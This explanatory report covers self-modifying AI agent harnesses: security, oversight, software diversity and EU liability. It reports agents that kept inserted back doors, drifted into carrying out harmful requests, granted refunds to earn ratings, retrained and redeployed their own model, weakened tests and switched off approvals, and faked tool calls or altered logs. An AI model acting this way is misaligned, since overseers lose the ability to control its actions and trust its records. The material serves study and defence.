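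Only tests aimed at this exact flaw made much difference, and even then only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction. SICA kept a restricted version of it. The altered Darwin Gödel Machine gained a safe tool but kept the unsafe one and sometimes still used it. These agents mostly kept their back doors because nothing removed them, unlike Thompson's compiler, which reinserted its own. An owner who knew when the poisoned tests arrived could restore an older harness from version control, but would lose later improvements. Without that knowledge, the owner would have little reason to look, since the insecure code still fetched the right pages.

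### Decline without an attacker

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term *misevolution* for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself. In one experiment, a coding agent saved strategies from ordinary programming tasks to its memory. Before saving any, it refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests. After three rounds, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Adding an instruction to treat memories as references, not rules, raised refusals only to 66.9%.

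The decline can also be sudden. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, the agent's safety was stable until about the sixtieth, then dropped. Shortly before the drop, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings. An audit after fifty conversations would have found nothing unusual. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current agents.

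More recently, *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated personal assistant much like the one in the household example. The researchers gave agents everyday tasks and let them revise their standing instructions, memory procedures or tools. They then froze each agent and gave it and an unchanged copy the same safety tests. Nobody attacked the agents at any stage.

The changed agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), and the unchanged ones failed none. This difference overstates the effect, because the researchers searched for tests that the unchanged agent passed and the changed one failed. Across all versions of the tests tried in the search, changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32.2%) and unchanged agents 833 times (24.3%). This comparison is fairer, although the researchers were still looking for failures, and it suggests that self-modification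 made unsafe behaviour about a third more common in these situations. The changed agents also completed more tasks (47.2% against 35.7%), so a gate that measured only task success would probably have approved many of the changes.

In the selected tests, changes to tools and skills caused failures most often (55.8%), compared with 38.8% for standing instructions and 37.1% for memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed private details from a document only if the caller asked, when it should have removed them by default. In other cases, an agent treated a request for speed or completeness as permission to skip confirmation. If the household assistant learned from one urgent school form that its owner wanted faster replies, it might stop asking for approval unless the gateway required it.

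A third group of experiments shows that harmful instructions from one session can resurface in another. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for learning skills, including OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and 15 then caused harm during ordinary tasks in a new session. However, half of the tasks the agents learned from were malicious. Replacing those with harmless tasks reduced the average rate of harm in new sessions from 13.1% to 1.5%. This suggests that a household could prevent much of this problem by keeping hostile requests out of the material its assistant learns from.

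### An agent that replaced its own model

An agent may also change the model it runs on. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by the AI security lab Irregular, describes experiments with an open-weights model, which anyone can download and alter. The model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application was supposed to translate ordinary requests into an invented query language, but at first it got every test query wrong.

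The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect answers and asked it to fix the system. They didn't mention training or replacing the model, but the agent had access to the weights and training tools and could deploy a new version. The agent decided that the model was the cause, trained it further and deployed the new version. This changed both the application and every future instance of the agent.

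Agents proposed training more often when they had the weights and training tools, and less often when the application's code offered a clear fix. The more capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole replacement. The behaviour therefore depends heavily on access, which an owner can restrict. An assistant that uses a company's model over the internet normally can't replace that model's weights.

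Irregular also demonstrated two lasting side effects of such updates. In one demonstration, a retrained model memorised sensitive information and could later repeat it without access to the source. In another, retraining removed a refusal that the model had learned. Both effects reached every service that used the model. If a household retrained its own model to read school notices better, the assistant could also become less resistant to hostile emails, even though the harness code had not changed.

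The simplest protection is to keep the weights where the agent can't write to them and to have a person approve any new model before deployment. Irregular also recommends separating permission to change the model from permission to maintain the software.

### Flaws in the approval steps

An approval step is also code and can have flaws. NanoClaw requires an administrator's approval before an agent can install packages. According to vuln.today's *Nanoclaw*, a page that collects published security flaws, versions before 2.1.17 didn't check who had answered the approval request, so a non-administrator who had the identifier of a pending request could approve or reject it. The flaw, CVE-2026-56402, has a severity of 7.1 out of 10.

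CVE-2026-56693, also fixed in 2.1.17, arose because NanoClaw enforced its restriction on which agents could create new agents only in a tool inside the agent's own container. A hijacked agent could skip the tool and write its request directly into the database that the host reads, and the host would carry it out. The host now checks the request itself, as Anderson's rule against bypassing a reference monitor would require. vuln.today lists no confirmed attacks using either flaw.

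Similar problems seem to be common in OpenClaw. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examines 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about OpenClaw's security. Access control failures were among the most frequent weaknesses it found, although it didn't confirm that attackers could exploit each one. A fix from the project wouldn't correct an approval routine that an owner had written separately.

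A change can also reach the harness without going through the model or its approval step. Many harnesses have *hooks*, commands that run automatically at events such as the start of a session. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested plugins that are harmless at first and gain a malicious hook in a later update. The harmful effect occurred in 77.0% of 1,000 test runs, and all seven harnesses tested were vulnerable. The model couldn't refuse the command because the harness ran it directly.

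The 77.0% figure assumes that the owner has already installed the plugin and received the update, so it isn't the probability that a household would suffer such an attack. But it shows a gap in gates that examine only the agent's own edits. An owner could close much of this gap by having the harness ask for permission whenever a hook is added or changed. Scanning the files is weaker protection, since three detection methods together missed 47.5% of the malicious updates in the study.

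### Reviewers with a veto and human supervision

Roesner and Kohno added a security reviewer to SICA's committee and told it to veto unsafe proposals. In the first round, the reviewer approved the instruction to switch off the certificate check because it judged that the test environment required it, and half of the held-out solutions were insecure. In the second round, it insisted on keeping the check, and all the solutions were safe. This one small experiment with one model suggests that a security reviewer can help, but that good test scores can also influence its judgement. The researchers propose a veto that the software enforces regardless of test scores. Ordinary security scanners could easily have found the flaw in this case, because the agents switched off the check openly.

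Checks on saved skills also reduce harm, but they can make an agent less useful. Mao and colleagues tested a method that removes unsafe steps from a skill when the agent saves it, and drops the skill if it later causes harm. On OpenClaw, harm in new sessions fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, while success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.3% to 40.7%. A gentler version kept success at 52.0%, with harm at 5.3%. Part of the reduction in harm came from curation itself, since a version that considered only usefulness reduced harm to 8.0% and raised success to 72.0%.

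Overseers can also monitor the model's written reasoning. Das and colleagues built a monitor that caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harm from changed instructions and memory, but only 54.8% of the harm from changed tools and skills. If a tool exposes private details by default, the model can call it without anything suspicious appearing in its reasoning.

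Human supervision may help more, although the direct evidence is limited. *Towards Healthy Evolution* (2026), cited by Roesner and Kohno, reports that even limited supervision substantially reduced the loss of safety in self-improving agents. But the supervisors were simulated, and real owners get tired, as the low refusal rate in Anthropic's permission-prompt experiment showed. People would probably supervise best if the software asked them only about changes to safeguards. An owner who can program might skim past a new email template but would probably notice an instruction to stop checking certificates.

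### Wheeler's check of one compiler by another

David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, described a way to detect Thompson's attack in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). Let *s* be a compiler's source code and *E* the suspect compiler that supposedly came from it. The tester first confirms that *E* reproduces itself when it compiles *s*. The tester then takes an unrelated compiler *T* and compiles the same source twice, where *T*(*s*) means the program that *T* produces from *s*:

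*E*₁ = *T*(*s*)

*E*₂ = *E*₁(*s*)

*E*₁ will usually differ from *E* byte for byte, because *T* translates code in its own way. But if *E* is faithful to its source, both programs implement the same code and should produce the same output when they compile *s*, so *E*₂ should match *E* exactly. If *E* contains a back door that isn't in the source, *E*₂ won't match it unless *T* has been compromised in a corresponding way. *T* doesn't have to be free of all faults, but an attacker would have to tamper with both compilers to escape detection.

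The comparison works only if a compiler always produces the same output from the same input. Monperrus's *The Coding Agent Bootstrap* describes a coding agent that similarly implements itself from a written specification. But two rebuilds of such an agent would almost certainly contain different code even without tampering, so a mismatch wouldn't be evidence of it.

Testers could have an agent with a different model rebuild the harness from the same specification, then compare how the original and rebuilt versions behave on the same tasks. The contaminated agents in Roesner and Kohno's experiments would be easy to detect right away on page-fetching tasks, where all 30 of their solutions were insecure, compared with none from the uncontaminated agents. A rarer fault could take hundreds of tasks to find. Testers would also have to separate dangerous differences from the many harmless ones between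 two independently written programs.

Even when every copy is identical, Wheeler's method shows only that a program matches its source code, which may itself be unsafe. In Roesner and Kohno's experiments, the harmful instructions were in the harness's readable text, so a faithful rebuild would reproduce them and pass the check. A reviewer could still find them by reading the text, which wasn't possible with Thompson's back door.

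Exact comparison is still useful for the parts of an agent that shouldn't vary. If a fork consists of published skills and a recipe for assembling them, a second computer can assemble the same files and compare their hashes. The same approach works for model weights, which nobody can usefully review by reading them. A household that runs a published open-weights model can compare its file's hash with the publisher's. The comparison would immediately reveal a replacement like the one in Irregular's experiments. The hash couldn't show what the retraining had changed, but the owner could restore the published file.

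## Whether varied forks are safer than one shared version

Comparing hashes works only on identical copies, and those copies share the same flaws, so an attacker who finds a way into one can use it on all the others. Some security researchers have therefore argued since the 1990s that computers would be safer if they differed more. If they are right, the differences that make forks hard to patch and audit might also protect them.

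### The case against software monoculture

Frederick Cohen was an early proponent of varied versions. In *Operating system protection through program evolution* (1993), he proposed automatically generating many equivalent versions of a program, meaning versions that give the same outputs for the same inputs. According to lecture slides of the same title that summarise the paper, an attacker who defeats one version may not be able to use the same attack on another.

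In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) based their argument for diversity on how much work an attacker must do. An attack script that works on one machine will probably work on thousands of others running the same software. If attackers had to craft each intrusion for a particular machine, only sites with valuable information would be worth the effort, and those sites could use stronger protection.

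Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, applied the argument to Microsoft Windows, which then ran on well over 90% of personal computers. They pointed out that a spare computer helps when the first one breaks down by chance, but not when an attack can reach both and both have the same flaw. Worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) such as Nimda and Slammer spread quickly because attacking the next target took so little guesswork. The trade association that published the report had campaigned against Microsoft, but the argument applies to any dominant program.

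*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes the same case about software that AI systems build and defend. If every stage relies on one family of models, an attack that works on one instance will work on the others, and there is no different system to detect it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) asks whether people should design economies of AI agents for diversity, to limit contagion. OpenClaw already offers attackers a large uniform target. In *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security*, the security company Sophos cites research that found over 30,000 installations exposed on the internet.

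### Expected losses among 10,000 installations

Suppose 10,000 households run an assistant, and any installation with a fatal flaw falls to an attacker. The numbers below are illustrative.

| | Chance of a fatal flaw | Expected losses | What usually happens | Chance that all fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared version | 1% | 100 | No losses | 1% |
| Independent forks | 1% each | 100 | About 80 to 120 losses | Practically zero |
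| Independent forks with less review | 3% each | 300 | About 267 to 333 losses | Practically zero |

If the shared version and the forks are equally likely to be flawed, variety doesn't reduce the expected loss. A household that faces a 1% risk with the shared version faces the same risk with its own fork. Variety only prevents all households from being harmed at the same time, which matters if 10,000 losses at once do more harm than 100 losses on each of a hundred occasions. They probably do, because banks and repairers couldn't help everyone at once, and an attacker could use 10,000 hijacked assistants together against someone else.

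The third row shows how easily worse review can outweigh this benefit. A $1,000 security review of the shared version costs each household ten cents, while reviewing every fork the same way would cost $10 million. Forks will therefore usually get less scrutiny, although nobody has measured how much this raises their flaw rate. If that rate were 3%, a household that considered only its own safety would choose the shared version, even if society as a whole preferred forks to avoid the small risk of total loss.

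Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reach a similar condition in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, which considers many institutions using one algorithm for decisions such as whom to hire. They conclude that using varied algorithms gives these decisions an informational advantage, provided the single algorithm is only about as good as each alternative.

The table also assumes that attackers exploit every flaw. If they attacked only a third of the flawed forks, the less reviewed forks would lose 100 installations instead of 300. Forrest and colleagues had this reduction in mind, and it depends on how much effort an attacker needs for each fork.

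The independence assumption keeps the losses close to their average. For *N* forks with flaw rate *p* and a correlation ρ between any two of them, the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is

√(*Np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)).

With ρ = 0, the standard deviation is about 10 installations. With ρ = 1, it is about 995, the same as for the shared version, because the forks all have the flaw or all lack it. Even ρ = 0.01 raises it to 100, which means that 10,000 forks spread the risk only about as well as 99 independent ones would.

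### Separately written programs that fail together

Engineers hoped to make critical systems more reliable through *N-version programming*, in which several teams separately write a program for the same task and the system follows the majority output. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reports the classic test of whether such programs fail independently. The researchers had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before they ran it on a million more.

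Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as others. Four people assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision.

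Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not apply to other programs, and the overlap does seem to vary. In *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, a later study of 20 programs, fewer than 12% of 61 faults showed any correlation, and proper testing would easily have caught most of those. Only two of the shared faults were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification.

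*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 23 models in five harnesses, writing in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests, and 27 of those never failed in the million that followed. But two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with 115 expected by chance. In 158 pairs, the two programs were written by different agents and both sometimes failed. In 87 of these pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

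Voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, mainly by outvoting the occasional bad program. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst trio failed 419 times. When two programs in a trio made the same mistake, they outvoted the correct one. Households wouldn't get even the limited benefit of voting, because each runs only its own fork.

### Flaws that models repeat

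Language models also share errors outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of the same pattern between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but on only 46 questions. Models can more easily make the same mistake on a multiple-choice question, which has only a few wrong answers, than in code, which can fail in many more ways.

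Code from different models can still share the same kinds of flaw. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini for the same three office scripts. Nine of the 17 kinds of flaw they recorded appeared in code from all three models, and 14 in code from at least two. All the scripts that sorted files could be exploited using symbolic links, the weakness behind NanoClaw's forwarding flaw. This evidence is thin because there were only nine scripts and the reviewer was a model, which listed the maximum of five flaws for every script and may have checked for the same few flaws each time. In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025), the ten most common weaknesses of each of eight models covered only 11 types in total, though the test tasks may have made those types more likely.

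*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an attacker could exploit such habits. The attacker has a model write some web applications, scans their code, and records which flaws tend to accompany which visible features, such as a login page or a file upload. The attacker then predicts the hidden flaws in a stranger's application, written by the same model, from its visible features alone. At least one prediction was correct for about 70% of applications, compared with 10% to 20% for the same number of random guesses. The study covered six models and 900 applications and cost $419. The predictions are of what code scanners flag, and in a manual check roughly a fifth to a quarter of those findings appeared to be false positives, so a correct prediction doesn't guarantee that an attacker can break in.

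Shared flaws are a serious problem for forks that one model writes from one skill. Suppose a skill tells each household's coding agent to add photo sharing but doesn't mention symbolic links, and the model habitually opens files without checking for them. The agents could write thousands of differently worded functions with the same flaw. An attacker could use one trick on most of them, but a patch for one function wouldn't apply to the others.

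Using different models to write the forks would help somewhat. When Kordonsky and colleagues made predictions with the wrong model's table, the share of flaws they found fell by about 16 percentage points, so the models' habits differ but overlap a good deal. Separate projects may also be more alike than they look. Dong and colleagues examined 53 projects for running agents that appeared on GitHub in February 2026, and 36 of them closely resembled OpenClaw.

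### Varying the layout or the behaviour

Both Cohen and Forrest's group wanted programs to differ only in ways that users would never notice. Forrest and colleagues changed a compiler so that it added a random 8 to 64 bytes of padding whenever a program set aside more than 16 bytes of a certain kind of memory. A known attack on a Linux printing program relied on the exact distance between two items in that memory, so it failed against the padded version. The padded program still did the same job, so its documentation and functional tests still applied.

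Preserving behaviour also makes attacks easier to detect. In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues describe running several variants on the same input and watching for any difference in their behaviour. They build the variants so that no single input can compromise them all. This wouldn't work with two households' forks, because the assistants would draft different replies to ordinary emails and cause constant false alarms.

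But randomised layout protects only against attacks that depend on layout. A link to the owner's tax return works wherever the code sits in memory, and so does a hostile email. The email's author may not need to know anything about the fork, because the email can ask in ordinary language for the tax return to be found and sent to a certain address, and the assistant's model chooses which of the fork's tools to use. In tests by Bai and colleagues, hidden instructions succeeded in all three harnesses, although at very different rates.

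Differences in behaviour can stop more kinds of attack, but they also hinder defenders. Forrest and colleagues considered giving system files a different name on every machine. They expected this to be highly effective against attacks on those files, but unreasonably hard on administrators without a secure way to look up the real names. A household's fork has no such lookup, so anyone investigating an incident has to learn how that fork works first. Fixes are also harder to deliver.

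Forks also tend to differ in sensitive parts of the code. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) classified more than 50 derivatives of OpenClaw and found that their changes were concentrated in security, execution and deployment. Some derivatives exist to make OpenClaw safer, but a mistake in any of these areas does more damage than one in a message template.

Leaving out unused features, as NanoClaw does, is the exception because it protects a fork without making it harder to understand. It also limits how many households a flaw in any one feature can reach. Owners could get the same protection by choosing from a shared set of well-reviewed skills, without having a model write a separate version for each household. They would still share any flaw in the common core.

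### Adapting an attack to each fork

The remaining argument for rewritten code is that attackers won't bother to study one household's fork. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that this protection is disappearing. Developing an attack used to take a lot of skilled work however many victims it had, so attackers concentrated on widely used software. AI agents reduce that work, which makes small and custom systems worth attacking even if most attempts fail.

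Suppose access to one household's mail is worth $50 to a thief. An expert who needs a day to break into a custom fork, at a cost of $1,000, would lose money on it but could profitably spend the same day on a version that 10,000 households share. If an agent can attempt the custom fork for $2 and succeeds one time in ten, each attempt returns $5 on average. Attacking every such fork is then profitable, and losses among the less reviewed forks in the earlier comparison approach the full 300.

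The position paper by Zhuo and colleagues gives limited evidence on the resources attackers would need, though other work supports parts of its argument. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) notes that models increasingly find unknown flaws even in code that experts have tested heavily, and predicts the same for generated code. Attackers could also search forks for known flaws, much as InfraScope, the system by Dong and colleagues, searches other programs. Maintainers had acknowledged 11 of its discoveries when the paper appeared. *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, a developer's post on the Dustycloud blog, predicts worms that switch techniques with each attack. None of these works documents a campaign against individually customised assistants.

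Attackers may not have to adapt a malicious skill to each fork themselves. If owners install one through a coding agent, that agent will fit the skill, including its harmful part, into each fork's code. Li and colleagues report that investigators eventually identified 1,184 malicious skills in OpenClaw's marketplace.

Keeping a customised fork private still gives it some protection. InfraScope reads source code, but a thief usually can't see a household's fork and has to probe it from outside, perhaps by sending emails and watching the replies. That takes time and may leave traces in the log. The owner can have a coding agent search the full code for flaws first. But if an owner finds a flaw or suffers an attack, a warning helps only the households whose forks have the same flaw.

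## Records of changes and responsibility for them

Other households can't tell whether a warning applies to them unless they know which harness the attacked assistant was running. The product name doesn't identify the harness, and if the agent modifies itself, the code found on the computer afterwards may differ from the code that was running when it took the harmful action. An investigator needs to know which model, instructions, tools and permissions were in force at that moment, and who had changed them.

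### Five records for one assistant

Gertler and colleagues propose five records. The first two in the table describe a release, and the other three describe each run (one session of the agent's work).

| Record | What it contains | In the household assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The version, the model and a description of each harness component | Version 2.4.1, its usual model, approval required for sending |
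| Parts declared changeable | What may and may not change, who can authorise a change, and what enforces this | Memory and tools may change; only the owner may change the approval rule |
| State at start | A copy or hash of the configuration when the run begins | Version 2.4.1 plus the calendar tool added in May |
| Material changes | The old and new values, who requested and authorised the change, how long it lasted, and any reversal | At 10:14 the assistant requested write access to the calendar, and the owner agreed |
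| State at end | The final configuration, the outcome and any files kept | The calendar tool can write; 14 replies sent |

A change is material if it alters the configuration of any of the eight harness components, the choice of model, or the ability to keep and undo changes. The log therefore doesn't need to contain every email or tool call.

This test is hard to apply to memory. If the misleading note about replies to the school counts as a material change, so does every harmless note, and these will fill the log. If only the rules for storing notes count, the investigator will find no record of the note that caused the trouble. A household could at least have the assistant save each note with its source, such as the email it came from.

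Gertler and colleagues filled in a sample specification for Claude Code from its public documentation. They found that Claude Code doesn't produce the three run records itself, although someone could reconstruct part of them from its session logs and permission events.

### Three edits that remove a safeguard

Gertler and colleagues use the term *progressive envelope degradation* for small edits that together remove a safeguard. The envelope is the set of limits that the harness places around the model. In the household assistant, their example of a weakened test, a tool with new write access and a dropped approval might play out over three weeks:

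1. A nightly test fails if any outgoing message lacks a recorded approval. The log occasionally loses an entry, so the assistant changes the test to ignore missing approvals.
2. The calendar tool can only read. The assistant gives it permission to create events, which sends invitations to the guests. Each invitation still needs approval.
3. The owner complains about the number of calendar prompts, so the assistant switches off approval for the calendar tool.

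Invitations now go out without approval, and nothing reports them. All three edits are needed to cause this. With only the first two, the owner still has to approve each invitation. With only the first and third, the calendar tool can't send anything. With only the second and third, unapproved invitations go out, but the test fails that night.

When each edit happens in a separate run, comparing the start and end of one run shows only one small change, so the reviewer has to compare the latest state with the release or the last audited version. The list of changeable parts can help catch the problem earlier. If only the owner may change approval rules, a program can block the third edit without any information about the other two.

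### Why the assistant shouldn't keep its own record

An agent that can switch off an approval may also be able to leave that change out of the log. Gertler and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into the July 2026 Hugging Face incident. METR found that the agents had shared techniques for faking tool calls, which made the log show a different command from the one that ran. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained such fakes, all on a small scale. Some agents also tried to alter earlier log entries, but METR couldn't establish that any had succeeded.

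An *append-only log* protects earlier entries by letting programs add new ones but not change or delete old ones. Hashes can make tampering visible. If *e*ₙ is entry number *n* and *H* is the hash function, the log stores

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ).

Changing entry 12 changes *h*₁₂ and therefore every later hash. An agent with control of the whole file could recalculate them all, so the logging program should regularly send the latest hash somewhere the agent can't write, such as the owner's phone. Once the phone holds *h*₅₀₀, any change to the first 500 entries will produce a mismatch with that copy. But the hashes can't reveal an event that was never logged, or show that an entry was true when the program wrote it.

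*Startup attestation* provides evidence of the harness's state when it starts. Before the harness runs, a component outside the agent's control computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a secret key, usually stored in a security chip. An outsider checking the harness first sends a random number, which the signature must include so that nobody can reuse an old signature. The outsider then compares the signed hash with the expected value. NanoClaw's startup check proves much less to an outsider because it keeps the expected values on the same computer, where the owner can reset them.

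Attestation identifies a fork's code but can't show that the code is safe, and the agent may change its tools an hour after the check. Gertler and colleagues therefore recommend recording each change where it takes effect and regularly comparing the log with the configuration observed by a separate program. The household's gateway could record every change to the approval rule and every message it releases. It wouldn't capture a new instruction inside the assistant's container or an invitation sent from the calendar company's servers. Gertler and colleagues would require the record to list such gaps, so that an auditor doesn't mistake a missing entry for evidence that nothing happened.

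### Bills of materials and HarnessCard

Simpler records already exist, such as a *software bill of materials*, which lists the packages in a program and their versions. If someone finds a flaw in the package that the Telegram skill uses, an owner with this list can check whether the fork contains the affected version. But the three edits would not change the list, because none of them changed a package. The list also wouldn't help much with a photo routine that a coding agent wrote for one household, because the routine has no publisher or version number.

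*Harness Engineering for Language Agents* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes HarnessCard, a template for reporting the harness used in a research paper. Its required fields include the model, instructions, tests, tools, memory policy, human interventions and permissions. A card for the household assistant could show the approval rule and the nightly test, so cards from before and after the three edits would differ. However, researchers fill in the card only once, when they publish. The main version also puts permissions and sandboxing in one field, whereas Gertler and colleagues keep them separate.

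*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) proposes a similar card, with more detail on things such as time limits, retries and tools that the model can't see. Both cards are mainly meant to make test results comparable and can quickly become outdated for a deployed agent.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists changes that make a profile invalid. An audit of the household assistant could include a similar list, with changes such as a new model or any new way to send messages. The owner would then know when to have someone audit the differences, without having to judge how important each edit is.

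### Who answers for a fork under the EU AI Act

The records can show who changed a fork, but not who is legally responsible for it. The EU's AI Act places most duties for a *high-risk* system on its *provider*. The provider is the person or organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under their own name. High-risk uses include recruitment, education and critical infrastructure, but an assistant that answers a family's email normally isn't high-risk.

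The Act also exempts much of what a household does. Article 2, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules. It also exempts individuals whose use is purely personal from the duties of *deployers*, the Act's term for those who use a system. As a result, nobody has a duty under the Act's high-risk rules to keep the family's approval rule working.

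Suppose the owner also runs a cleaning company and has the assistant rank job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 25* (consolidated text, July 2026) lists three ways to become the provider of a high-risk system: putting one's name on it, substantially modifying it, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The cleaning company would become a provider in the third way, even if nobody had changed any code. If an employee had customised the assistant for this work, the company would probably still be responsible, because it uses the system under its own authority.

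The personal exemption covers only deployers' duties, so the outcome is less clear if a parent uses the assistant to rank applicants for a nanny job. Read literally, Article 25 could make the parent a provider.

Upstream would no longer be the provider of the company's system, but it would have to supply technical documentation, explain known failures and give the company access for testing. Upstream can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody may turn its assistant into a high-risk system. The developer of a paid skill, unlike that of a free, open-source one, would have to agree in writing with the company on what help to provide.

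The model's developer has separate duties for the model itself. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), someone who retrains a model may become the provider of a new one if they use a third of the original training computation. The law firm Freshfields explains that if that person can't find or estimate the original figure, the threshold for ordinary general-purpose models is a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations.

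A household would be far below this threshold. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter (one of the numbers a model learns) for each token of text. Retraining a model with 30 billion parameters on a million tokens of school notices would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 1/185,000 of the threshold. The household wouldn't become the model's provider even if the retraining removed an important refusal, because the threshold is based on computation rather than changes in behaviour.

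### When a change is substantial

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a change "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The conformity assessment is the process that shows whether a system meets the requirements.

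Many changes to a harness could qualify. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, suggests that guidance should consider changes to agent scaffolding, system prompts, outside tools, filters and human oversight. In one of his examples, a personnel department uses the vendor's settings page to lower the score an applicant needs to be shortlisted. This may change the risks to applicants even though the code stays the same. In another, the vendor switches to a newer model, and the legal result depends partly on whether the original assessment anticipated the switch.

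Schnurr notes that, under the EU's guide to its product rules, a new assessment doesn't have to repeat tests of anything the modification left unaffected. Auditing by difference is based on the same idea. For an agent, though, it is still hard to determine what a changed instruction affects.

An agent may also take on a new purpose without anyone choosing it. A general assistant with access to a company's files might begin sorting applications while clearing an inbox. Schnurr argues that Article 25 suits such cases poorly because it depends on identifying someone who changed the purpose. The Commission's draft guidelines, as summarised by the law firm Arthur Cox, cover agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose, but classifying an agent as high-risk doesn't identify who made it high-risk.

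These high-risk duties don't apply yet. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), moved the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For most systems already in use by then, the duties will apply only if the design changes significantly afterwards. An agent that rewrites its own harness could make such a change without its owner noticing.

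### The Cyber Resilience Act and the duty to fix flaws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and connected devices on the EU market. Schnurr explains that its definition of a substantial modification closely follows the AI Act's. The test in the Commission's draft guidance is whether an update creates new routes for attack, or makes known attacks more likely or more harmful. By this test, merging a security fix should not normally count as substantial, but adding a chat channel that strangers can write to might.

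Someone who substantially modifies a product and supplies it commercially takes on a manufacturer's duties under the Act, but an owner who keeps a fork at home doesn't. Cohen's company, NanoCo, might well have these duties if it supplies its customers' forks in the EU.

Manufacturers must deal with flaws during a support period, normally at least five years, and provide free security updates. They must keep a software bill of materials that covers at least the packages their product uses directly. If they learn that attackers are exploiting a flaw, they must give the authorities a first warning within 24 hours. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must also tell the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written. This could help fixes made in commercial forks reach the upstream project.

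Developers who give away open-source software outside any commercial activity don't have a manufacturer's duties. Organisations that provide lasting support for open-source software intended for commercial use have lighter duties, such as having a security policy and cooperating with authorities. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the reporting duties start on 11 September 2026 and most of the others on 11 December 2027.

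Even then, the law wouldn't guarantee a fix for the third household in the forwarding example. NanoCo might have to repair its own `forwardAttachedFiles`, but the Act doesn't require anyone to look for the same flaw in a photo routine that one family's coding agent wrote.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn make some changes without a new assessment. Under myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a copy of the original provision, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Annex IV specifies what that documentation must contain. Without this exception, a self-modifying high-risk agent could hardly operate, because its provider would have to arrange a new assessment after every substantial change.

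The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes this kind of learning as automatically adapting how a system carries out its functions. An agent that rewrites its own tool for sorting applications seems to fit this description. A feature that an owner orders from a coding agent fits less well, although the general definition of a substantial modification also excludes changes foreseen in the assessment.

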